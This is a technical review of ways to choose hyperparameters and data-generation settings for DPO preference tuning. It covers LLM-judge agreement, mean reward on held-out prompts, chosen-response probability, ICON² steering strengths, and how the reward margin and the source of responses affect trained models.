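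The 4B model has three different best learning rates, depending on the weights. The two ways of averaging produced very similar rankings, with correlations of at least 0.90 at every size, but the top setting differed at 4B and 8B. Someone who only wants a shortlist could use either, but someone who will train a single configuration has to decide first how much accuracy elsewhere they would give up for a gain in conversation, which no proxy can determine.

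For a conversational assistant, Mahadik and colleagues recommend selecting on several chat benchmarks and then checking each static benchmark for regressions. This is reasonable, though the chat average is not perfectly stable either. They repeatedly resampled the benchmarks within each group and checked whether the same configuration still won among the nine tested at every model size. With the four chat benchmarks, it did in 52% to 94% of resamples, depending on model size, compared with 11% by chance.

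Using one chat benchmark is riskier. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses win rate on AlpacaEval to choose settings for two DPO variants. For one variant, the best of five values scored 23.5% and the runner-up 19.6%, each with a standard error of about 1.4 or 1.5 points. If those errors are independent, the gap is slightly less than two standard errors of the difference, so the runner-up might actually be better. The gap for the other variant was 5.6 points, which is more convincing.

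More prompts would reduce that kind of noise, but not the disagreement that Mahadik and colleagues found between benchmarks. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the chat benchmarks ranked nine configurations almost identically, with a mean correlation of 0.92. AlpacaEval's ranking correlated negatively with all three, from −0.17 to −0.42. The researchers suspect the judging method but did not test this explanation. AlpacaEval uses the judge's probabilities for a single token, while the other three have the judge write out an assessment.

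### What two judges can show

All four chat benchmarks depend on a judge model, so they might agree only because they share one. To check, Mahadik and colleagues had two judges, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, score the same responses under the same rules. For models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, the two judges' rankings by average chat score correlated at 0.90 to 0.98. This makes it unlikely that the Qwen judge was simply favouring the habits of its own model family.

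Averaging also matters here because the judges sometimes agreed much less on individual benchmarks, with correlations of 0.45 on MT-Bench at 14B and 0.57 on Elo at 8B. At 4B, the judges had the same five configurations in their top five on three of the benchmarks, and four of the five in common on Arena-Hard.

At 0.6B, the correlation between the judges was −0.27, and on Elo it was −0.73, so the "best" configuration depends on the judge. This is a problem for anyone hoping to tune a tiny model with little compute and reuse the result. The researchers suggest that the responses of such a small model may be too similar for judges to tell apart reliably.

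High agreement still doesn't show that the judges are right. Suppose both judges like long responses, and some configurations produce longer responses than others. The judges' rankings of the configurations would then correlate highly even if readers found the longer responses no better. Earlier research has found that judge models can be biased by a response's length, whether it appears first or second, and whether they wrote it themselves. Using a second judge exposes a bias only if the second judge doesn't share it.

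The Llama result shows how hard it is to rule this out. AlpacaEval's score is corrected for length, but the scores that Mahadik and colleagues report for the other three chat benchmarks are ordinary win rates and ratings. Those three may agree partly because they reward length, and AlpacaEval may disagree because it doesn't. AlpacaEval may also simply be wrong. Only human ratings of the same responses could settle it, and Mahadik and colleagues recommend targeted human assessment wherever two judges disagree and the decision matters.

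### Mean reward on held-out prompts

A reward model can replace the judge. The trained model answers a fixed set of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and the average is the measure. Rewards include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, but this doesn't matter when comparing two models on the same prompts. If $c(x_i)$ is the constant for prompt $x_i$, the difference between the mean rewards of models A and B is

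$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(r(x_i,y_i^A)+c(x_i)\big)-\big(r(x_i,y_i^B)+c(x_i)\big)\Big],$$

and the constants cancel. Unlike validation loss, this measure doesn't involve $\beta$, and it evaluates responses that the model actually generates.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used mean reward to compare training methods in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*. They chose hyperparameters and checkpoints by mean reward on 1,024 validation prompts, then reported results on 1,024 other prompts from the same source and 805 from AlpacaEval. Separate prompts are important for the final report because luck probably inflates the winning setting's score a little on the prompts used to select it.

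Mean reward was precise. Over three DPO runs of an 8B model, it was 5.503 on the test prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.016, compared with 5.284 for the SFT model. The improvement is about fourteen times the half-width of the interval. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the 8B model on two different sets of prompts. Mean reward rose steadily during training and clearly separated the two prompt sets, while MT-Bench scores fluctuated too much to be of much help.

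Another measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which the trained model's answer gets a higher reward than the SFT model's. The two measures can disagree, because the size of each improvement affects mean reward but not win rate. With a 70B model and one of the objectives tested, training on four responses per prompt instead of two raised the mean reward from 5.774 to 5.788 but lowered the win rate from 78.7% to 77.1%. These were single runs, and the difference may be noise.

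Sun and colleagues made mean reward a valid measure by treating one large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the ground truth. They used it to label the training pairs and to score the results. In an ordinary project, the ground truth is what people prefer, and the reward model only approximates it. When they trained against a reward model learned from the preference data, the learned model's scores kept rising while the ground-truth reward fell. Their results show that mean reward can detect small differences between trained models, but not that people would prefer the configuration with the highest score.

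### The probability of chosen responses

Some warning signs can be read from the training logs without a judge or reward model. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) studied DPO for a customer-service agent, a 9B model that talks to a simulated user and calls tools to look up or change records. Each of the 161 preference pairs came from a successful and a failed attempt at the same task. At the point where the two attempts diverged, the successful attempt's action was used as the chosen response and the failed attempt's action as the rejected one.

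Tang trained 16 configurations, with four values of $\beta$, three learning rates and four run lengths. A full grid would have needed 48. Each trained model then attempted the tasks of tau2-bench, a benchmark with 375 tasks in four domains, so full training checked the signal directly. The most useful signal was the chosen reward,

$$\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x),$$

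which is negative if training has made the chosen response less probable than it was under the reference model. Tang reports three of the 16 configurations in detail:

| β | Learning rate | Steps | Chosen reward | Margin | Reward accuracy | Result on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 0.93 | Highest average of the 16 |
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 0.91 | Banking score collapsed to 0.01 |
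| 0.15 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 0.94 | Severe forgetting in airline and retail tasks |

Selecting by margin or by accuracy would have picked the configuration in the last row. Its margin is the largest because training pushed the rejected responses down even further than the chosen ones. The rejected reward, which is the chosen reward minus the margin, is −2.80 in the first row and −6.21 in the last. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected rewards, so it can keep falling while the model becomes less likely to take the correct action.

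Unlike validation loss, the sign of the chosen reward means the same thing at every $\beta$. But it only divides configurations into two groups and can't rank those within a group. Tang also used benchmark scores to choose the final configuration, whose chosen reward was barely positive at +0.03. The evidence is weak, because the paper reports no rank correlation or regret for the 16 configurations and no error bars, and its preference pairs came from the same tasks as the evaluation. DPO raised the average reward only from 0.338 to 0.355.

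The signal may also suit this kind of data unusually well, because the chosen actions came from the agent's own successful attempts. Making them less probable means unlearning something the agent could already do. In a chat dataset where other models wrote the chosen responses, making those responses less probable would not necessarily do the same harm.

Yuan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on chat. When they added a term to the DPO loss that rewards keeping chosen responses probable, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 24.3% to 26.1%, while its raw win rate stayed at 21.9%. They chose the term's weight by its AlpacaEval performance, so this small gain probably overstates the benefit slightly.

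## How can a reward model and synthetic data rank settings before training?

All of those measures need a trained model for every candidate, but a practitioner can check data-generation settings before training. Chen and colleagues do this for the steering settings of ICON². They generate responses under each candidate setting, score them with a reward model, and pick the settings using only those scores.

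### Steering a model towards better and worse responses

At each layer, a language model represents each input token as a list of numbers, called activations. This list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and moving it in a particular direction can change how the model behaves. ICON² uses four such directions, for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and a general mixture of good qualities.

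To find the honesty direction, Chen and colleagues run 1,024 instructions through the model twice. In one pass, the system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's text) is "You are an honest assistant." In the other, it is "You are a dishonest assistant." They record the activations at the last token, the only position that takes in the whole input. For instruction $i$ and layer $l$, the difference between the two passes is

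$$v_i^l = h_i^{l,+} - h_i^{l,-}.$$

Both passes contain the same instruction, so subtracting one from the other should cancel much of what depends on the instruction's subject and leave mainly the effect of the system prompt. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then reduces the differences at each layer to one direction, $u^l$.

The choice of instructions makes little difference. Directions from 1,000 instructions and from the full dataset had an average cosine similarity of 0.9987, where 1 means they point the same way. Models trained on data from the two sets of directions had length-controlled win rates of 17.88% and 18.01% on AlpacaEval 2.

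To generate a response, ICON² adds a multiple of the direction to the activations of every token in a range of layers:

$$\hat{z}_k^{\,l} = z_k^{\,l} + \gamma\,u^l.$$

Here $z_k^l$ is the activation of token $k$ at layer $l$, and $\gamma$ is the steering strength. A positive $\gamma$ produces the chosen response and a negative $\gamma$ produces the rejected one, so each instruction needs only two responses, compared with five for the sampling method that Chen and colleagues use as a baseline.

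The model also writes the instructions. Given only the opening of its chat format, it continues with a plausible user request. Chen and colleagues generated a million instructions this way and kept the 100,000 whose activations aligned most strongly with one of the four directions. They steered the responses to each instruction along its best-matching direction.

ICON² labels the positively steered response as chosen without checking that it is better. If the steering is too weak, the two responses in many pairs will differ little, or the worse one will be labeled as chosen. If it is too strong, the text deteriorates. Users therefore have to choose a positive strength, a negative strength and a range of layers.

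### Choosing the two strengths

Chen and colleagues tried six positive and six negative strengths on an 8B Llama 3 model, using 20,000 instructions that the model had generated. They scored every response with ArmoRM, a reward model that rates 19 qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, and weights them according to the instruction.

| Size of γ | Mean reward with positive γ | Mean reward with negative γ | Share of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher |
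|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17.435 | 17.229 | 0.872 |
| 0.03 | 17.483 | 17.188 | 0.898 |
| 0.05 | 17.511 | 17.162 | 0.935 |
| 0.1 | 17.624 | 16.213 | 0.948 |
| 0.3 | 17.021 | 15.210 | 0.992 |
| 0.5 | 16.742 | 14.445 | 0.998 |

(The last column compares each negative strength with a positive strength of 0.1.)

For the chosen responses, the paper uses the steering strength with the highest mean reward, 0.1. The mean rises up to that strength and then falls, which fits the paper's explanation that weak steering does too little and strong steering adds noise.

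The absolute scores are hard to interpret. *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (2024) filters its data with a threshold of 0.02 on scores from the same reward model. This suggests that the original scale is much smaller and that Chen and colleagues multiplied their scores by a constant. Multiplying the scores wouldn't change the ranking, but a practitioner shouldn't expect scores near 17.

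The rejected responses need a different rule. Picking the highest mean reward would select −0.01, which gives the smallest contrast with the chosen responses, while picking the lowest would select −0.5, where the responses may be plainly broken. Chen and colleagues first require the chosen response to outscore the rejected one in more than 90% of pairs. Among the strengths that pass, they take the one with the highest mean reward, −0.05. In symbols, if $\bar r(\gamma)$ is the mean reward at strength $\gamma$ and $P(\gamma)$ is the share in the last column, the two choices are

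$$\gamma^+ = \arg\max_{\gamma>0}\,\bar r(\gamma), \qquad \gamma^- = \arg\max_{\gamma<0,\;P(\gamma)>0.9}\,\bar r(\gamma).$$

This treats the two strengths one after the other, so it needs only 12 sets of responses to choose among 36 combinations.

Choosing the passing strength with the highest mean reward keeps the gap between chosen and rejected responses small. Chen and colleagues argue that a very large gap makes the two trivially easy to tell apart, so the model doesn't learn subtler preferences and may exploit superficial cues instead. This is plausible because pairs with a wide margin contribute little to the DPO gradient. Their experiment with opposing system prompts is consistent with this, as the trained models learned to separate those pairs almost perfectly but performed little better than the SFT model.

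However, the mean gap can be misleading. Changing the setting from −0.05 to −0.1 triples the gap, from 0.46 to 1.41, but raises the share of correctly ordered pairs only from 0.935 to 0.948. This may be because the stronger setting ruins a minority of responses and leaves most of the others nearly unchanged. If so, reading the lowest-scoring responses would be more informative than looking at the average.

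The table also lacks a row for unsteered responses, which would help explain a jump in the scores near zero. Mean reward rises by 0.206 between steering values of −0.01 and 0.01, but by only 0.048 between 0.01 and 0.03, a step of the same size. Chen and colleagues do not discuss the jump. Without the unsteered score, readers cannot tell whether even the weakest steering has a large effect or whether something else differs between the positive and negative runs.

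### A threshold that makes the choice

The mean reward of the rejected responses falls every time the steering gets stronger. The strength with the highest mean reward among those that pass is therefore always the weakest one that passes, and the threshold alone determines the result:

| Required share | Negative strength selected |
|---|---|
| More than 0.85 | −0.01 |
| More than 0.89 | −0.03 |
| More than 0.90 | −0.05 |
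| More than 0.94 | −0.1 |
| More than 0.95 | −0.3 |

Raising the threshold from 0.89 to 0.95 makes the selected steering ten times as strong. Chen and colleagues say the share should typically exceed 0.9 but don't explain why they chose that number.

At a threshold of 0.9, the choice between −0.03 and −0.05 is very close. The weaker setting has the higher mean reward, 17.188 against 17.162, but its share of 0.898 misses the threshold by 0.002, or about 40 of 20,000 pairs.

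Chance alone could account for a difference of that size. The standard error of a share $p$ measured on $n$ independent pairs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is 0.0021 for $p = 0.898$ and $n = 20{,}000$. If 0.898 were exactly right, a fresh set of 20,000 instructions would still put −0.03 above the threshold about one time in six. To place it two standard errors below 0.9 would take about 92,000 instructions.

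The choice of the positive strength doesn't have a similar problem. The 0.1 setting beats the runner-up by 0.113, and with 20,000 instructions the standard errors are only a few thousandths of a point.

### Can 100 samples replace 20,000?

Generating responses to 20,000 instructions at 12 strengths, or 240,000 responses, would take about 74 GPU-hours at the rate Chen and colleagues achieved. They spent 61.6 GPU-hours generating response pairs for the roughly 100,000 instructions in their main dataset.

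They therefore tested whether a smaller sample would do. They drew 100 instructions at random from the 20,000, recalculated the means and shares, and repeated this 100 times. They conclude that 100 samples are enough to find the best settings and that the whole procedure takes less than one GPU-hour.

The compute estimate is plausible. Testing twelve strengths on 100 instructions requires 1,200 responses, which would take about 0.4 GPU-hours at the same rate. At the rate of Mahadik and colleagues' 8B runs, training one model on 20,000 pairs would take roughly 8 GPU-hours, and training one for each of the 36 combinations would take about 290, before any evaluation.

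For the −0.03 setting, Chen and colleagues report an average share of 0.899 with a standard deviation of 0.0013 across the repetitions. By the formula above, random draws of 100 instructions should give a standard deviation of about 0.030, more than twenty times as large. For the share to vary as little as reported, each draw would have to contain about 14,600 of the 20,000 instructions.

A standard deviation of 0.0013 is impossible for shares calculated from 100 pairs, because each share must be a whole number of hundredths, such as 0.89 or 0.90. If 100 such shares average 0.899, some must be 0.89 or lower, so the standard deviation must be at least about 0.002, even allowing for rounding. The reported values for four of the other five strengths are impossible for the same reason.

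The figure Chen and colleagues reported for this setting doesn't match the standard error of the average over 100 repetitions either, which would be a tenth of the standard deviation, or 0.0030. The preprint and the published version of their paper contain the same figures, and neither explains them.

The mean rewards aren't consistent with simple random sampling either. At a strength of 0.1, the 100 repetitions average 17.674, with a standard deviation of 0.042 between repetitions. An average of 100 repetitions should typically fall within about 0.004 of the full-data value, 17.624, but this one is 0.050 away. At three of the negative strengths, the averages match the full data to the third decimal place. The procedure or calculation must have differed from the description.

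Judging from the results on all 20,000 instructions, 100 samples are probably enough to choose the positive strength. If the reported standard deviations of the mean rewards are right and each strength gets its own random sample, the 0.1 setting would beat the runner-up about 98% of the time. Using the same 100 instructions for every strength should make the choice even more reliable, because differences in difficulty between instructions would cancel.

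One hundred samples are too few for the negative strength. The table shows how often each of the three weakest settings would have more than 90 correctly ordered pairs out of 100, assuming the shares from the full data are exact.

| Negative strength | Share on all 20,000 | Chance of passing with 100 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.872 | 16% |
| −0.03 | 0.898 | 43% |
| −0.05 | 0.935 | 88% |

The −0.03 setting would pass in more than two draws out of five, and would then usually be preferred to −0.05 for its higher mean reward. The −0.05 setting would fail in about one draw out of eight. Someone repeating the procedure with 100 samples could easily choose a different negative strength than Chen and colleagues did.

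Using 1,000 instructions would reduce the standard error of the share to about 0.01 and take about four GPU-hours for all 12 strengths. That is enough to separate −0.05 from −0.01, but −0.03 would still be too close to distinguish. When two settings are that close, it is sensible to train with both, which would take about 16 GPU-hours at this scale.

### Checks against trained models

Chen and colleagues compared the reward scores with training results. They built preference datasets from 20,000 instructions, using different steering strengths and three ranges of layers (2 to 12, 10 to 20 and 20 to 30). They then trained the 8B Llama model on these datasets with DPO and measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

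The middle layers gave the best trained models at every strength, for both positive and negative steering. Responses generated with those layers also had the highest rewards, so choosing layers by reward would have found the right range without training. Chen and colleagues say that choosing strengths by reward also agreed with the training results, but they don't report a rank correlation or regret.

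These runs are not an independent test of the selection procedure, because Chen and colleagues derived it from the same runs. Those results may also have influenced their choice of the 90% threshold. Any threshold from 0.898 to just below 0.935 selects −0.05. An independent test would require fixing the threshold in advance, applying it to another model, and then training that model at both the selected and neighbouring strengths.

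It is also unclear how much the win rates would vary across repeated runs. Chen and colleagues say in their paper's checklist that they left out error bars because the judge model runs at temperature 0 and so adds no randomness. But the trained models sampled their AlpacaEval answers at a temperature of 0.7, and another training seed would have produced a somewhat different model. The benchmark also has only 805 prompts, which alone gives a standard error of roughly 1.4 percentage points at a win rate of 18%, so small differences between neighbouring strengths may be noise.

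A second check used six static benchmarks, including MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The table gives the average score at each strength.

| Size of γ | Six-task average, varying positive γ | Six-task average, varying negative γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 75.232 | 75.435 |
| 0.03 | 75.875 | 76.302 |
| 0.05 | 76.238 | 76.945 |
| 0.1 | 76.945 | 74.786 |
| 0.3 | 75.428 | 71.495 |
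| 0.5 | 73.235 | 68.775 |

Chen and colleagues don't say which negative strength they used while varying the positive one, or which positive strength they used while varying the negative one. The score of 76.945 appears in both columns, at a positive strength of 0.1 and a negative strength of −0.05, which suggests that both columns include the same trained model, built with those two selected strengths.

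Both selected strengths have the best score in their column, so their normalised regret is zero. Ranking the six positive strengths by mean reward gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the six-task average. Only 0.01 and 0.3 swap places, so the rank correlation is 0.94. A random ordering would do as well less than 1% of the time.

For the negative strengths, mean reward has a rank correlation of 0.77 with the six-task average, but choosing by mean reward alone would give −0.01, for a regret of 0.18. The 90% requirement avoids that mistake here. The choice of threshold is fragile, but in this case a small error in the chosen strength does little harm. If a small sample had led to −0.03 instead, the loss would have been 0.6 points and the regret 0.08.

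The two checks differ on which strength matters more. Chen and colleagues conclude from the AlpacaEval runs that positive steering has the larger effect, which fits the finding in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) that DPO performance depends mainly on the quality of the chosen responses. On the six static benchmarks, however, changing the negative strength moved the average by up to 8.2 points, compared with 3.7 for the positive strength. Most of the 8.2-point range comes from negative strengths of −0.3 and −0.5, so badly degraded rejected responses seem to harm the model's other abilities.

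Chen and colleagues used the selected strengths for their main training runs on 98,000 pairs. The Llama model reached a win rate of 23.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 18.4% for the best of the other data-generation methods. A 7B Qwen2 model reached 20.0%, compared with 17.4%. The Qwen2 result shows that the same strengths can work on another model, but Chen and colleagues don't report comparing strengths on it, so a different setting might have done better.

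### What the reward scores cannot rank

In all these experiments, Chen and colleagues trained for one epoch with $\beta$ fixed at 0.1, the learning rate at $5\times10^{-7}$, and the batch size at 128. The reward scores therefore ranked only data-generation settings. They could not have ranked values of $\beta$ or the learning rate, which have no effect on responses generated before training.

Those fixed values may also affect which steering strength is best. The learning rate was half the lowest value that *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* searched, and $\beta$ was at the top of its range for DPO. Both choices tend to keep the model close to the reference model. With a higher learning rate or a lower $\beta$, the model would learn more from each pair, including the pair's flaws. The best negative strength might then be different, and the reward scores would not show the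 difference.

Other work suggests that $\beta$ may need retuning when other parts of the process change. *Pre-DPO*, which trains with a different reference model, generally needed a larger $\beta$ than ordinary DPO. *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* generates new preference data over several iterations and tries six values of SimPO's $\beta$ for each optimisation run. A practitioner who picks a steering strength in under an hour will still have to tune $\beta$ and the learning rate.

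Mean reward is also unsuitable for comparing sources of instructions, because it gives a fair comparison only when every candidate answers the same prompts.

Yet the source of instructions had a large effect. To find this out, Chen and colleagues had to train the Llama model on 20,000 steered pairs from each of four sources. Without filtering, the win rate ranged from 11.1% with instructions from an earlier synthetic method to 17.1% with the model's own instructions. Filtering raised each win rate by 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points.

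Chen and colleagues also compared the steering directions by training. On the Llama model, the general direction alone gave a win rate of 16.1%, the three specific directions gave 18.6%, and all four together gave 23.2%. A reward model could have helped compare these options before training, as long as the responses generated with each option answered the same instructions, but they don't report such a test.

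### Methods that score the pairs

Several related methods also use scores to choose training data, but they rank preference pairs, or ways of forming them, rather than settings. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) addresses a problem much like choosing the negative strength. It identifies a case where the usual pairing of the highest- and lowest-scoring samples fails, and looks for a better place to take the rejected response from.

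The study models the rewards for each prompt as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and sorts the responses into seven positions on that distribution. Pairing each position with every lower one gives 21 combinations. The study builds a preference dataset from each combination and trains a model on it. Taking the rejected response from $\mu - 2\sigma$ was critical for good results.

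The lowest-scoring response becomes a worse choice to reject as the number of samples grows, which may be because it falls too far below the mean. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five samples is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 100 is about 2.5 below, past the best position. The ICON² results also showed that the worst available response was not the best one to reject.

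The $\mu - 2\sigma$ rule is better supported by training results than the 90% threshold, because it comes from a systematic comparison of 21 datasets. However, it needs many responses per prompt to estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma$, while ICON² needs two. Both methods depend on a good reward model.

Other methods score each pair and keep only the highest-scoring ones. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) uses a new metric, alignment potential, to select 40% of a dataset, about 24,000 pairs. Models trained on those pairs did better than models trained on pairs selected by the reward model's margin, by the implicit margin, or at random.

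The implicit margin $\beta\Delta$, the quantity inside the DPO loss, is zero for every pair before training, so it can't rank anything at that stage. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) instead computes each pair's margin from a Llama 3 model that had already been through DPO and the SFT version of that model. It uses the margin as a measure of difficulty to select 10% of the data, then trains a different model on that subset. This method needs a finished DPO model, but not a new one for each candidate.

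*DCRM* (2025) comes closer to comparing data-generation methods. It proposes a measure of response-pair quality and studies three common types of preference dataset, using DPO to train on each. In one type, both responses come from the same model and a reward model labels them. In another, the chosen response always comes from a model with a higher overall ranking.

One could score a setting by generating a few hundred pairs with it and averaging any per-pair score over them. The choice of score would matter a great deal. For example, ranking ICON²'s negative strengths by average reward margin, with larger margins counted as better, would have selected −0.5, which had the lowest average score on the six benchmarks.

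## When does a better reward score before training mean a better model after it?

Choosing a steering strength by reward score, as Chen and colleagues did for ICON², assumes that the reward model scores responses roughly as people would and that training on responses with better scores produces a better model. Even a reward model that judges every response correctly might not help choose a strength if the difference it detects has little effect on training.

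Few studies rank settings by reward and then train a model with each. More often, researchers build several preference datasets that differ in a known way, train a model on each, and compare the results. These experiments mostly use DPO and vary how the data are made, so they can't show whether a proxy would correctly rank values of $\beta$ or the learning rate.

### Better chosen responses

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* reports some of the clearest results. The researchers collected five responses to each prompt and ranked them with a 27B Skywork reward model. They then trained an 8B Llama model on different pairings of these responses, using three seeds for each pairing. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7%.

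| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |

Improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response made a difference of at most 2.9 points. On Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, the corresponding figures were 5.7 and 1.7.

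The paper derives a formula that helps to explain this. If the chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones come independently from $\pi_l$, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The rejected responses affect the trained model only through a ratio: how often a text appears among the chosen responses, divided by how often it appears among the rejected ones. If two methods of generating rejected responses differ only in how often they produce text that almost never appears among the chosen responses, the ratio for that text is close to zero with both methods, so switching between them hardly changes the trained model.

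Another experiment in the paper makes a small test of two proxies possible. The researchers built six datasets with different combinations of chosen quality and reward gap, and trained a model on each:

| Dataset | Mean reward of chosen responses | Mean gap to rejected responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| B | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| C | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| D | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
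| E | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| F | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

Ranking the datasets by the mean reward of their chosen responses gives a rank correlation of 0.97 with the win rates. A and B tie for first place, so the regret is 0 or 0.12, depending on which one is chosen. Ranking the datasets by the gap gives a correlation of only 0.49 and puts C first, for a regret of 0.32.

This is encouraging for anyone who picks a positive steering strength by mean reward. However, these datasets were designed to differ widely in the quality of their chosen responses, so they are easy to rank. The settings a practitioner can't decide between will usually be much closer in quality.

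*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports smaller gains from improving an existing dataset. The researchers had the model generate several responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, kept the one that an 8B Skywork reward model scored highest, and used it to improve the chosen side of the pairs. The model trained on the improved pairs beat one trained on the original pairs in 52.7% of comparisons, and in 58.6% after a second round. The paper gives no error bars for these win rates, and 52.7% is close to an even split.

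### Wider margins

Researchers disagree about whether a larger gap between the two rewards makes better data. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) reports that it does, based on models trained on three sets of 5,000 pairs with score gaps of 1, 2, and at least 3. On the first step of Multi-IF, a test of following instructions over several turns, the models scored 75.1, 75.5 and 76.5, respectively. On SysBench, which tests adherence to system prompts, the model trained on pairs with a gap of 1 did worst on all three measures, but the one trained on a gap of 2 did slightly better than the one trained on larger gaps on two of them.

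The paper's explanation is that wide gaps protect against labelling errors. If the judge's scores are a little off, a gap of 1 can easily have the wrong sign, while a gap of 3 probably won't. The chosen responses in the wide-gap pairs may also have been better, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gap size.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* tested margins much more systematically. The researchers applied 21 ways of pairing responses to four models based on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which gave them 84 trained models. They sampled 200 responses per prompt and scored them with ArmoRM, the reward model that Chen and colleagues also used.

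For the instruction-tuned Llama model, the win rate was 48.2% when the chosen response scored two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected response scored two below. When the rejected response instead scored one standard deviation *above* the mean, making the margin very small, the win rate fell to 34.6%. The largest possible margin, between the highest- and lowest-scoring of all the samples, gave a win rate about 3 points below 48.2%. If 48.2% was the best result for this model, choosing by margin alone would have a regret of at most 0.22.

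Training on the pairs with the largest margin produced the lowest training loss of the six datasets compared, and the researchers suspect overfitting. None of the 84 models did worse on this benchmark than its SFT starting point, so a bad choice of pairs only reduced the improvement there.

These findings are easier to reconcile if we consider how the margin grew. A larger margin usually helps when it comes from raising the chosen response's reward, but has little effect when it comes from lowering the rejected response's reward and the two responses are already clearly different. In the comparisons of A with B and C with D above, the chosen responses were identical, and the larger margin added only 1.4 and 0.8 points.

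The training objective can matter too. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* describes an experiment that started with 10,000 prompts and added 10,000 more in different ways. One way was to take ordinary UltraFeedback prompts. Another was to have the model rewrite existing prompts and keep the new pairs with the largest reward margins. The results for an 8B Llama 3 model were:

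| Data added | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 42.7% | 35.8% | 35.0% | 28.5% |
| Rewritten prompts, largest margins | 40.0% | 41.1% | 31.4% | 32.6% |

On both benchmarks, DPO did better with ordinary prompts and SimPO did better with rewritten ones. A score computed only from the two datasets would rank them the same way for both objectives, so it would be wrong for one. The datasets differ in their prompts as well as their margins, so this doesn't show that large margins suit SimPO in particular.

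### Responses from the model itself

Mean reward also doesn't measure where a response came from. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* tested mixing in rejected responses that were on-policy, meaning generated by the model being trained. The win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with 10% on-policy data, and to 39.2% with 20%. The chosen responses had a mean reward of −0.93 in all three datasets, so ranking the datasets by that measure would have produced a tie.

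With much worse chosen responses, adding 10% on-policy data raised the win rate only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Not every benchmark improved, either. With the better chosen responses, the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are truthful, fell from 58.6 to 56.7.

Kim and colleagues give a theoretical reason why the source matters. In an idealised setting, a DPO step doesn't change the probability of a response that never appears in the data, so if the data contain nothing like what the model would write, much of its ordinary behaviour gets no direct training signal.

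In a real language model, training on one response also changes the probabilities of others. When Kim and colleagues trained on a single pair, a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more probable. With many pairs, these effects added up, and many chosen responses became *less* probable. Scoring the data with a reward model before training can't show whether this will happen.

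### Pairs that are too easy to tell apart

A clear separation between responses can mean very little, as an experiment by Chen and colleagues shows. They generated the chosen response with a favourable system prompt, such as one asking for a helpful assistant, and the rejected response with the opposite prompt, instead of steering the model's activations. They trained the model on these pairs and tracked how often it favoured the chosen response (its reward accuracy).

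| Model and data | Reward accuracy, step 50 | Step 150 | Step 600 | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no DPO | | | | 5.59% |
| Llama 3 8B, steering | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 16.07% |
| Llama 3 8B, opposing prompts | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 5.90% |
| Qwen2 7B, no DPO | | | | 9.95% |
| Qwen2 7B, steering | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 17.24% |
| Qwen2 7B, opposing prompts | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9.75% |

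(Win rates are length-controlled, on AlpacaEval 2.)

Both models learned to separate the opposing-prompt pairs almost perfectly but gained practically nothing. Chen and colleagues think the models learned superficial cues. A request to be helpful may add polite phrases, such as an offer of further help, while a request to be unhelpful may make the answer curt. A model can lower the DPO loss just by detecting these cues.

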